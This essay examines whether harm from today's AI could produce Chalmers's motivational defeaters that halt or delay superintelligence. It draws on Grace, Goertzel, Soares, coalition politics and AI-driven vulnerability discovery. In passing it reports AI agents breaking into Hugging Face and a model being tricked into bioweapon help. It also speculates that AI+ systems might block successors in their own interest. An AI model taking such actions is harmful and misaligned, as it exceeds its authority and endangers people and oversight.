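# Would harm from today's AI stop people building more advanced AI? Chalmers's manifestation obstacles

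## Chalmers's argument and the obstacle of not wanting to build

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, the new machines do the same, and so on until they produce systems far more intelligent than any human. Many writers call it the singularity. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's reasoning as an argument with numbered premises, so that opponents could see what they had to deny. He concluded that machines far more intelligent than humans will exist within centuries unless something prevents it. He thought the most likely obstacle was that those able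 to build such machines would not want to, or that someone would stop them.

People could lose the will to build more advanced AI for several reasons, including harm from weaker systems. Those who have lost privacy or work to AI, or who see its benefits go to others, might refuse to let anyone build something stronger. Whether such a refusal could prevent superintelligence depends on what it would have to stop and for how long, and the details of Chalmers's argument determine both.

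### The argument and its time scales

Chalmers uses three labels. *AI* is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Everyday usage is looser, and "AI" in the ordinary sense covers many weaker systems too, including the ones whose harms people already know. With the labels in place, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

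1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods, which Chalmers still counts as roughly centuries. He chose long periods to keep the claim conservative, and thought "within years" would be a reasonable reading of the later steps. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Some people in the industry now expect much shorter periods. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) disputed this in *Sam Altman says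 we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would give them AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the evolution of intelligence might be extraordinarily rare, and that intelligent observers would still find themselves on a planet where it had happened.

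Chalmers bases the second premise on what he calls extendible methods, which designers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously one of them. Programming and machine learning probably are, because programmers can nearly always improve a program, and a better learning algorithm or more training should produce a better system.

The third premise depends on the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and humans build a system 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent again, and so on. At 10 percent a generation, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the human level. If each generation doubles the intelligence of the last, it takes seven. But if returns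 diminish, so that a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the series never gets more than about 21 percent above the human level, and no explosion occurs. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that humans can start building, and for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

Critics have concentrated on this thesis. Chalmers's main evidence for it is that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to make a very large difference to what gets designed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and cannot show what happens over many rounds of improvement. He adds that Turing's gift was for design, and that many of his contemporaries may have been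 more intelligent without sharing it. Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find in most fields. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry doubled the number of transistors on a circuit about every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so it needed huge increases in labour and capital to maintain that pace.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the empirical evidence, that the feedback from AI automating AI research could outpace diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the dispute as a threshold. In its model, each extra percent of cumulative research changes the growth rate of AI technology by *r*\* − 1 percent, where *r*\* measures the returns to research after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.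 An explosion happens if and only if *r*\* is greater than 1. The slower of two rates limits those returns: how fast effective computing power grows, and how fast the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks.

The first steps in Good's chain are already happening. Developers use AI to help write the code of new AI systems and to run experiments that improve them, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes. But gains over a few generations do not guarantee sustained acceleration, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) treats whether they compound as an open question.

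### Three kinds of obstacle

According to Chalmers, an explosion needs three things. Some ability must amplify itself, other abilities that people care about must grow with it, and those who have the abilities must use them. He names an obstacle to each.

*Structural obstacles* are failures of self-amplification. Human intelligence might be near the upper limit of what is possible, humans might be unable to design anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish as just described. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. A *correlation obstacle* would arise if one ability exploded without any other ability of interest increasing with it, for example if programming ability soared but the ability to do science, wage war or make peace did not improve. Chalmers left open how strongly such abilities are correlated, but suspected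 that enough of the correlations would hold to make the explosion interesting.

A *manifestation obstacle* arises when people could build more intelligent systems but don't. Chalmers had no decisive argument against any of the three obstacles, and was inclined to think this one the most serious. Reluctance explains a halt in AI progress only if developers could have continued. If progress slowed because researchers ran out of good ideas, the obstacle would be structural, even if the public was complaining loudly about AI at the time.

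Chalmers calls whatever produces a manifestation obstacle a *defeater*, meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. To sort defeaters, he assumes that, generally, someone who is able to do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So if someone who is able to do something doesn't do it, either the circumstances or the motivation fell short.

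*Situational defeaters* are unfavourable circumstances. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or energy or money might run out. Chalmers admits that the category's boundary is unclear, because a severe enough shortage may mean that the ability never existed. *Motivational defeaters* come from not wanting to build, or from wanting to prevent building. Harm done by AI can fall under either heading. Chalmers mentions that artificial systems might themselves cause a disaster that stops technological progress, which would be a situational defeater because it would destroy the means of building. A leak of medical records or a wave of layoffs does not destroy those means, so it could stop development only by changing what people want.

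Motivational defeaters divide into disinclination, which is not wishing to build, and active prevention, which is stopping others from building. Chalmers thinks it possible that most humans will become disinclined to create AI or AI+ as the event draws closer. For active prevention, he suggests legal, financial and military means. The difference matters because very few people are able to build the most capable systems. If those few are keen, the work will go ahead even if most people are disinclined. The majority's reluctance can stop the work only if the few come to share it or the majority acts to prevent them from building.

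AI+ systems, too, might not want successors, either because humans designed them that way or because they work out that successors would be against their interests, and they might have the power to block further progress. According to a similarly speculative essay in MIT Technology Review, passing on the motivation for a big idea is hard, and intelligences that invent ever more absorbing technologies for themselves might settle at a fixed point, where the process stops producing anything new. Believers in the singularity reply, Chalmers reports, that a single AI+ that greatly values creating still better systems would be enough to overcome any reluctance. He grants that this may be right if such a system comes first, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to control it.

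These cases belong to different stages of the argument, since defeaters can arise on the way to AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. Human resentment of present-day harms would have most of its effect at the early stages, while humans still build the systems or at least decide whether to continue.

Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but that it was far from obvious there would be any defeaters at all. He offered both as personal judgements, without probabilities. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answered 26 commentaries on his paper, he restated his division of defeaters and described the motivational ones as disinterest or a decision not to create successor systems. He spent far more of the reply on the premises, and said that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure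 of intelligence space. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis.

A few of them did discuss motivation. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), agreed that disinclination was the "most (but not very) likely defeater", and Goertzel, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), used Chalmers's ranking as the starting point for his own proposal. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan considered motivational defeaters, while the writer Pamela McCorduck thought structural ones were more likely. Chalmers's ranking therefore had some informed support, though his supporters were also making educated guesses.

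### Whether "absent defeaters" empties the claim

Each line of the argument holds only if there are no "defeaters", and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thought this exception ruined the argument. He had heard Chalmers present it at the City University of New York before the paper came out. By Pigliucci's account, when someone asked what a defeater was, Chalmers named almost anything, human or natural, that could get in the way of AI. Pigliucci objected that without a classification of defeaters, the argument shows only that a thing will happen unless something stops it, which is true of everything. He also complained that Chalmers was extrapolating from the growth of computing power. The philosopher Richard Brown replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the argument starts from the fact that a blind process produced human intelligence, and does not depend on extrapolation. Chalmers himself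 writes in the paper that hardware trends are a poor guide, because the bottleneck is software.

The published paper supplies what Pigliucci found missing on defeaters. Chalmers points out that his conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that would prevent a singularity, so he defines the term more narrowly. A defeater keeps an existing ability from being used, so lacking the ability does not count as one. This gives the first premise content, because it could turn out to be false. If well-funded laboratories, in peacetime and with every wish to succeed, tried for several centuries to build human-level AI and failed, no defeater would excuse the failure and the premise would be false.

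Chalmers also says that opponents of the singularity must specify where they think the case fails: at a structural obstacle (and which one), a correlation obstacle, a situational defeater or a motivational one. Proponents must argue that none of these will occur. A smaller version of Pigliucci's complaint still holds, because the conclusion is conditional. It doesn't by itself show how likely superintelligence is, since that depends on how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers accepts this. He writes that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot rule out disaster, disinclination or prevention, and that anyone who wants to estimate their likelihood has to argue on other grounds. For disinclination and prevention by humans, those grounds are facts about how people, companies and governments behave.

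### From a harm to a refusal

In his passage on motivational defeaters, the only reason Chalmers gives for humans to stop is the danger of a future intelligence explosion, not harm that AI has already done. Humans might decide that a singularity would be bad and prevent the research that could lead to it. The cadets and staff at West Point with whom he discussed government prevention had the same danger in mind. Someone who turns against AI because it took her job or exposed her medical history is reacting to past harm, and she may have no opinion about superintelligence.

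The idea that harm from today's systems will stop people from building much more capable ones is therefore a further causal claim, compatible with Chalmers's argument but not part of it. It has five steps:

1. People blame AI for a harm.
2. They object to more capable AI, and not only to the harmful use.
3. Their objection becomes a decision by builders or by governments.
4. The decision binds every developer capable of building the more advanced system.
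5. The decision lasts.

All five have to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 17 percent chance. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a story can sound likely at every step and still be unlikely overall. Even if the chain breaks, other motivational defeaters are possible, because people could still refuse to build out of fear of the explosion, which is the case Chalmers had in mind.

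Harm from today's AI might not lead people to stop building more advanced AI. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI program to read its customers' medical records, and the records leak. The customers might blame the program, but they might equally blame the company for careless security, the thieves, or the regulator, in which case the leak wouldn't turn them against AI. Even if they did blame the program, the obvious demand would be that insurers stop giving medical records to such programs, and a legislature could grant that in full without affecting AI research.

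That demand is for a *use limit*, a rule or refusal about what an AI system may be used for. A *capability limit* is a rule or refusal about how capable a system anyone may build. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces draft treaty text that sets a capability limit. Under it, states would undertake not to develop artificial superintelligence by any means and to prevent its development within their borders. Since nobody can be sure at what point further progress would produce superintelligence, the draft also forbids activities that materially advance toward it. To work, a capability limit has to cover systems less capable than the ones people fear, so it restricts systems that many people would find useful.

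Only capability limits bear directly on Chalmers's premises. A country could forbid AI in insurance, hiring and policing while its laboratories went on to build AI+. Use limits might still have an indirect effect if they made advanced AI unprofitable and investors withdrew, but that would take a great many limits, covering most of what makes the technology valuable. Evidence that people want AI regulated, or are angry about something it has done, therefore does not establish the second step, because it does not show whether they want to limit capabilities or only uses.

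The third step requires someone with the power to act. Researchers can leave the field, a company can stop training larger models, or a legislature can pass a law. Anger has no effect on what gets built unless one of them acts on it. The fourth step is difficult because the argument requires only one successful builder. If nine out of ten capable developers stop, the tenth can still produce AI+, though perhaps later than all ten would have together.

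Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries for superintelligence to arrive, so a moratorium that delayed it by ten years would not make the conclusion false. For that, people would have to keep refusing to build it for generations, including people who had never experienced the harm that led to the refusal. Chalmers did not find it obvious that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. For someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, however, a ten-year delay would be an enormous change, even though it would change only the date.

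## The case that reluctance will stop or long delay advanced AI

A loss of will is the easiest of Chalmers's obstacles to imagine, because people need only decide not to build more advanced AI. A ceiling on intelligence or shrinking returns to research would not depend on anyone's decision.

Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, draws the same contrast between sunrises and conservation laws, which are inevitable, and human action, which isn't. He thinks people who call superintelligence inevitable switch between two time scales. Over a million years almost anything will happen, but that doesn't mean anyone should build superintelligence now, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually gives nobody a reason to die today. Borretti therefore wants any claim of inevitability to specify a number of years, and he disputes the claim that superintelligence is bound to arrive within about ten.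 Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries, so it could be true even if Borretti is right.

### Grace's argument for slowing down

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made a fuller case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote for people who already feared that AI might cause human extinction. In her experience, they put enormous effort into making superintelligence safe but hardly considered trying to stop or slow its development.

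She first disputes the belief that people will sooner or later build whatever they can. They pursue very few of the technologies they could build, she argues, and nobody deliberately builds a machine that only harms its owner. If a superintelligence would probably destroy whoever switched it on, people would build one only by mistake.

Grace lists about ten fields of valuable technology, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering, where she guesses that concern about safety or ethics has made progress much slower than it could have been. Minor obstacles can also delay a technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people usually think. The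 penicillin example is better evidence that a valuable technology can be delayed than that it can be abandoned.

The usual objection to slowing down is that a less careful country or company will get there first. Grace answers with some simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. In an ordinary arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In what she calls a suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds, and builders also lose the unit they spent. A third game mixes the two, with a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything. The payoffs to one player are:

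| What happens | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 percent chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse one in the suicide race, whatever the other player does. In the mixed game, each player does best to copy the other. If the other player holds back, building gives −1 and holding back gives 0. If the other player builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10.

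With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, never build if it is above 90 percent, and do what the other player does if it is in between. Grace stresses that she made up the numbers, and that the loss from human extinction is not really ten times the cost of the research. If the loss from destruction is 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 percent to about 8 percent, which is within the 5 to 10 percent range she gives for the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable at the level of risk that many experts estimate, provided each side trusts the other to hold back. But a builder who puts the risk at 1 percent is in an arms race and has no selfish reason to stop.

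In a more elaborate model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the opponent puts all its effort into speed, and half of one player's safety work carries over to the other. The careful player still does best by putting all its effort into safety. Doing so gives up any chance of finishing first, but it brings the opponent halfway to full safety. This gives one side a reason not to race, though it would not prevent superintelligence, because the opponent would still build it.

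Grace has since illustrated the point with analogies. In Time in 2023, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person is tempted to sprint because someone clumsier might sprint first. Her *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) distinguishes whether people are racing from whether racing is in their interest. Rival cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. An article in Lawfare criticizes the race metaphor without relying on extinction. It objects that the metaphor implies a finish line, and argues that the benefits of an American lead are marginal and don't justify skipping the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive.

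Matthew Barnett, commenting on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), denied that developers are caught in a trap of this kind. He argued that they would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else and that the benefits of AI would be widely shared, so each laboratory already considers much of the harm to society when it weighs its own interests. He thinks they race because they disagree with more cautious people about the size of the risks and benefits. If so, developers could stop without a treaty once the evidence changed their estimates. Grace sees a larger gap between private and public interests. She writes that most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal.

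Finally, Grace complains that people have dismissed slowing down AI without examining the idea. They treat a delay as worthless if it can't last forever, and they imagine that coordination means a miraculous world government. Much coordination needs no central agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because it is in almost nobody's interest, and social punishment can maintain a norm that few people would defend on its merits. Grace tentatively favours slowing AI, though she allows that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years and expects any halt to end eventually. She adds that regulation and public distaste have often delayed things for much longer.

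Most of Grace's argument concerns harm that people foresee. The games and the comparison with worthless machines both depend on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The list of slowed technologies covers both foreseen and past harm, since worry about safety sometimes follows an injury and sometimes comes before one. Past harm matters most to Grace's further claim that people can obstruct a technology without understanding it. Public dislike can seriously hold back genetic engineering even if few opponents know how it works, and badly aimed regulations still slow things down. If Grace is right, a woman who lost her job to AI could help delay superintelligence without having any opinion about it.

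### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Norms and self-interest might not restrain a determined builder. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a response to Chalmers, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might restrain such builders with an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with powers of surveillance. People would build it either to prevent the singularity forever or to delay it until they understood how to bring it about well. Goertzel offered this as one plausible way for motivational defeaters to arise.

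Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, had already sketched the design. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a very large number of robots. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to prevent technologies that threatened its work, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

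He proposes this because he doubts that humans can restrain themselves. He thinks halting technological progress is impractical, and expects small groups to become able to do more damage while governments become less able to watch them. If the United States gave up AI, he writes, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. He also assumes that a Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably turn out well, and that a permanent ban on new technology is undesirable.

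One successful builder is enough to produce advanced AI, but the Nanny could watch every laboratory and intervene. However, the Nanny is itself what Chalmers calls an AI+, a machine more intelligent than humans, so it would come too late for anyone who had hoped to prevent such machines. Humanity would have to complete the first two steps of his argument to block the third. The 200-year version would only postpone the third step, since the Nanny must eventually give way to something more intelligent. Chalmers's conclusion would be false only if the Nanny lasted forever.

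Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that a Nanny could be built in time. A Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so he expected that by the time one existed, an ordinary system at the next level of intelligence would exist too and make it obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but one breakaway group could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel disagrees, because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while radically redesigning itself, which he regards as the harder problem.

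He concedes that installing a Nanny would require either one party to seize power or the strongest governments to cooperate more closely than they do today. Governments that could cooperate so closely might be able to limit AI directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, verify compliance, and leave people free to use current, safe applications. *AI pause will likely backfire* objects that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. That objection applies at least as strongly to a Nanny that watches everyone.

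The Nanny also makes more sense as a response to harm people foresee than to harm they have already suffered. Goertzel wants it because of the destructive potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Someone who had turned against AI because it took away her privacy would be unlikely to accept worldwide surveillance as the remedy.

### From present harms to a coalition

Another version of the case starts from harms that people can already see. A laid-off illustrator or the parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot can testify before a legislature, whereas extinction has no victims yet. Even *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, which accuses campaigners of taking a one-sided view of complex issues, concedes that messages about job loss and harm to children motivate people to act.

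Different harms also lead different people to oppose AI. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes child safety advocates, labour groups from taxi drivers to Hollywood actors, opponents of local data centres, and experts who fear for humanity's survival. Some of them have begun to act together. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the conservative figure Steve Bannon joined progressives, unions and faith groups in a declaration of 34 principles for AI. Leicht observes in *Press Play To Continue* that this bipartisan mix has made advocates of a pause hopeful.

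Members of such a coalition can make the same demand for different reasons. For example, if enough towns refuse data centres because of their effect on the neighbourhood, developers will have less computing power to train their next systems, even though no town has set a use limit or a capability limit. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Borretti quotes, jokes that AI is a problem for a "plucky coalition of obstructionists", in a society that excels at strangling innovation.

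Agreeing on the demand may still be difficult. Understanding AI doubts that the groups can unite, because some opponents of AI regard warnings about extinction as industry hype. People who fear extinction also disagree with one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate in which every participant thought AI dangerous, yet they could not agree on what a pause meant, whether it was possible, or whether it would help. There was some agreement that a successful pause would ban the most capable models and leave smaller ones available. Such a ban would not directly help a writer or driver who has lost work to an existing model.

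The coalition also has to answer the argument from foreign competition. Amba Kak, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI Action Plan to mix tech industry wishlist*, complained that whenever campaigners ask about jobs, air, water and children, the reply is "But what about China?" The two versions of the case support each other here, because present harms give many people a motive to object, and Grace's games give them a response to the claim that their country has no choice but to race.

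Their pressure could work because so few organisations can build the most advanced systems. Borretti counts two companies at the frontier, both in one city. They must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, and they hire from the same small pool of people. His count is strict, since it excludes Google DeepMind, which he mentions as one of the places those people come from. He thinks only the United States and China are in the race. He also asserts, without giving evidence, that the companies have little political power to oppose regulation. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown, and she suggests also putting pressure on hardware makers and the chip trade. Carl Shulman, in the discussion under Sharpe's essay, agrees that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies. But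 he warns that an early pause by the United States alone would narrow its lead and leave less room for caution later, when caution would matter more.

This concentration may not last. Grace quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that suitable chips are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. On this view, restraint by the leading companies only delays advanced AI unless progress in hardware and software also stops. A coalition that wanted a long delay would therefore have to secure limits on chips and research while only a few firms and governments needed to agree, then keep them in force as the number of capable builders grew.

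Some opponents of a pause think it could last a long time. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums on technology into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that legislators later turned into indefinite bans. He thinks an indefinite AI pause would be bad but is somewhat plausible, and that it is more likely if activists push for a pause without specifying its terms.

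### What the view predicts

If harm from today's AI is going to stop more advanced AI, we should expect complaints about particular uses to turn into support for limits on capability. That support would be strongest among people whom AI has harmed, or who have seen it harm others. If it is strongest among people who study the most capable systems, fear of future harm is the more likely cause. Groups with different grievances would agree on a demand to restrict training or the supply of chips. Leading developers would then hold back even when this puts them at a disadvantage, or the American and Chinese governments would force them to. The limits would also remain after people stopped talking about the harm that prompted them.

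The change might come suddenly, after a *warning incident*, an event that does limited harm but is taken as a sign of much greater harm to come. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* judged a pause or slowdown "pretty likely" after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That year the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Proposals and hopes are weak evidence for the view unless developers actually slow down. The view would be hard to defend if harm and anger kept growing while companies went on training more capable systems and legislators restricted only how people use them.

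## The case that reluctance will not arise or will not last

People who doubt that reluctance will stop advanced AI tend to conflate two arguments. The first is that harm from AI doesn't make people refuse to build more of it. The second is that people may well refuse, but the refusal won't last. A moratorium that collapsed after ten years would support the second argument but count against the first.

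The two arguments also concern different steps between a harm and a lasting refusal. Harm may not lead to refusal if people don't blame AI, don't object to more capable AI, or can't get someone powerful to act. Even if they succeed, the refusal may not last, because the decision has to bind every capable developer and keep binding them.

### Harm as a reason to build more

When a product fails, its users usually want a better one. If a hospital's AI program misses tumours, the natural complaint is that it isn't good enough, which a more capable program would fix. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how AI companies might reason this way after a catastrophe. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a bioweapon, the companies might say that the trick worked only because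 the model was too dumb to see through it, so the solution is a smarter model. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want development halted, present this response as something to fear.

When the harm comes from misuse, legislators can restrict the use without limiting capability. That works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), points out that leading developers can filter access to dangerous abilities, but nobody can add filters to copies already downloaded. If restrictions on use keep failing for this reason, limits on capability become easier to argue for.

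Some harms also create a need that AI can help to meet. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) considers whether several kinds of disaster would turn people against AI development. It predicts little hostility after a pandemic that someone started with AI's help, because investigators might never establish that AI was involved and doctors would probably be using AI to fight the disease. Armed robots are frightening, but a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers will want its own army to have them. Ukraine's General Staff credits robotic platforms with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent.

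This reasoning covers harm from AI that fails or falls into the wrong hands, but it doesn't extend easily to harm from AI that works as intended. For example, a better translation program does not give a translator her job back, and a more capable model cannot make leaked medical records private again.

### Software flaws

Computer security shows how demand for repair can build up. In 2026 researchers and companies used AI to search program code for flaws on a larger scale than ever before. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws for the year by 13 November. A separate tracker counted 97,664, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI.

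Microsoft's monthly security fixes show the same rise. The company fixed 570 flaws in July, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026), and 974 in September, according to CyberScoop. The August total was lower, at 419, but still about five times that of a typical month before AI-assisted discovery, according to The Record. By the same baseline, September's total was nearly twelve times that of a typical month. The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) attributes the surge to the powerful cybersecurity models that Anthropic and OpenAI released earlier in the year.

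Attackers can use AI to find the same flaws that defenders can, so defenders want AI at least as good as the attackers'. A stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one missed, which gives defenders a reason to want each new generation before attackers get it. After hackers misused its model Claude in 2025, Anthropic used a version of this argument to justify continuing to develop such models. It said that the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence. In Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday* (2026), the researcher Narang expects the number of security fixes to keep climbing as more advanced models become available.

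Flaws are also being found faster than they are fixed. In a newsletter from the security training organisation SANS, reproduced by Fullerton College, Skoudis calls AI "astonishingly good" at finding flaws but says that repairing them is a very different problem, which still needs a skilled person. This backlog gives companies a reason to pay for AI that can write reliable repairs.

Limits on how AI can be used can increase demand for it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used Chinese models to defend itself. It could not use the leading American models because the Trump administration had required their developers to restrict the models' cybersecurity abilities. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 companies and other organisations to form an alliance for open AI security tools. Platformer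 regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort, but the lobbying was for more access to capable AI.

One weakness of the example is that the flood of flaws has so far done little visible damage. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent or so of published flaws. At that rate, they exploit roughly 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, compared with about 670 in 2025, but CyberScoop found no matching surge in attacks on flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The lack of a public backlash is therefore weak evidence of how people would react if hospitals or banks repeatedly went offline. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concedes that at some point people would stop tolerating the disruption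 and begin to doubt that AI defence could keep up with AI attack.

A defender who wants the next model may still support a halt. If nobody could build stronger models, defenders could fix the flaws that existing models can find, without worrying that attackers would soon have something better. A security manager might prefer a halt that bound everyone but, failing that, want the strongest model on the market. She would be like a player in Grace's mixed game, where each player does best to copy the other.

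### Soares on warning incidents

Many people who fear superintelligence have hoped that a warning incident would make governments act sensibly. Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had already tested this hope. In early 2021 he was advising effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, to practice for AI by getting governments to respond sensibly to biological risks. Gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, was an obvious target because the pandemic had just shown what a new virus could do, whether or not this one had leaked from a laboratory.

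Soares thought a ban should have been fairly easy, because governments often pay for the research, few scientists do it, and hardly anyone profits from it. Yet after a disaster that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he wrote, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He saw little reason to expect governments to do better with AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it and for which the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

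The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in reply that Soares's inference rests on a single case. A government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier, so he kept some hope, perhaps 10 percent, that governments would handle AI sensibly. In the essay's discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, other readers listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and the loose weapons of the former Soviet Union. One commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", which is far from true of AI. Nuclear weapons are harder for Soares to explain, because many governments had reason to want them but few acquired them.

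The gain-of-function example has also changed slightly. By August 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledged on their companion page that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research with public money, though they saw little or no global coordination. So there was a response, though it was slow and partial.

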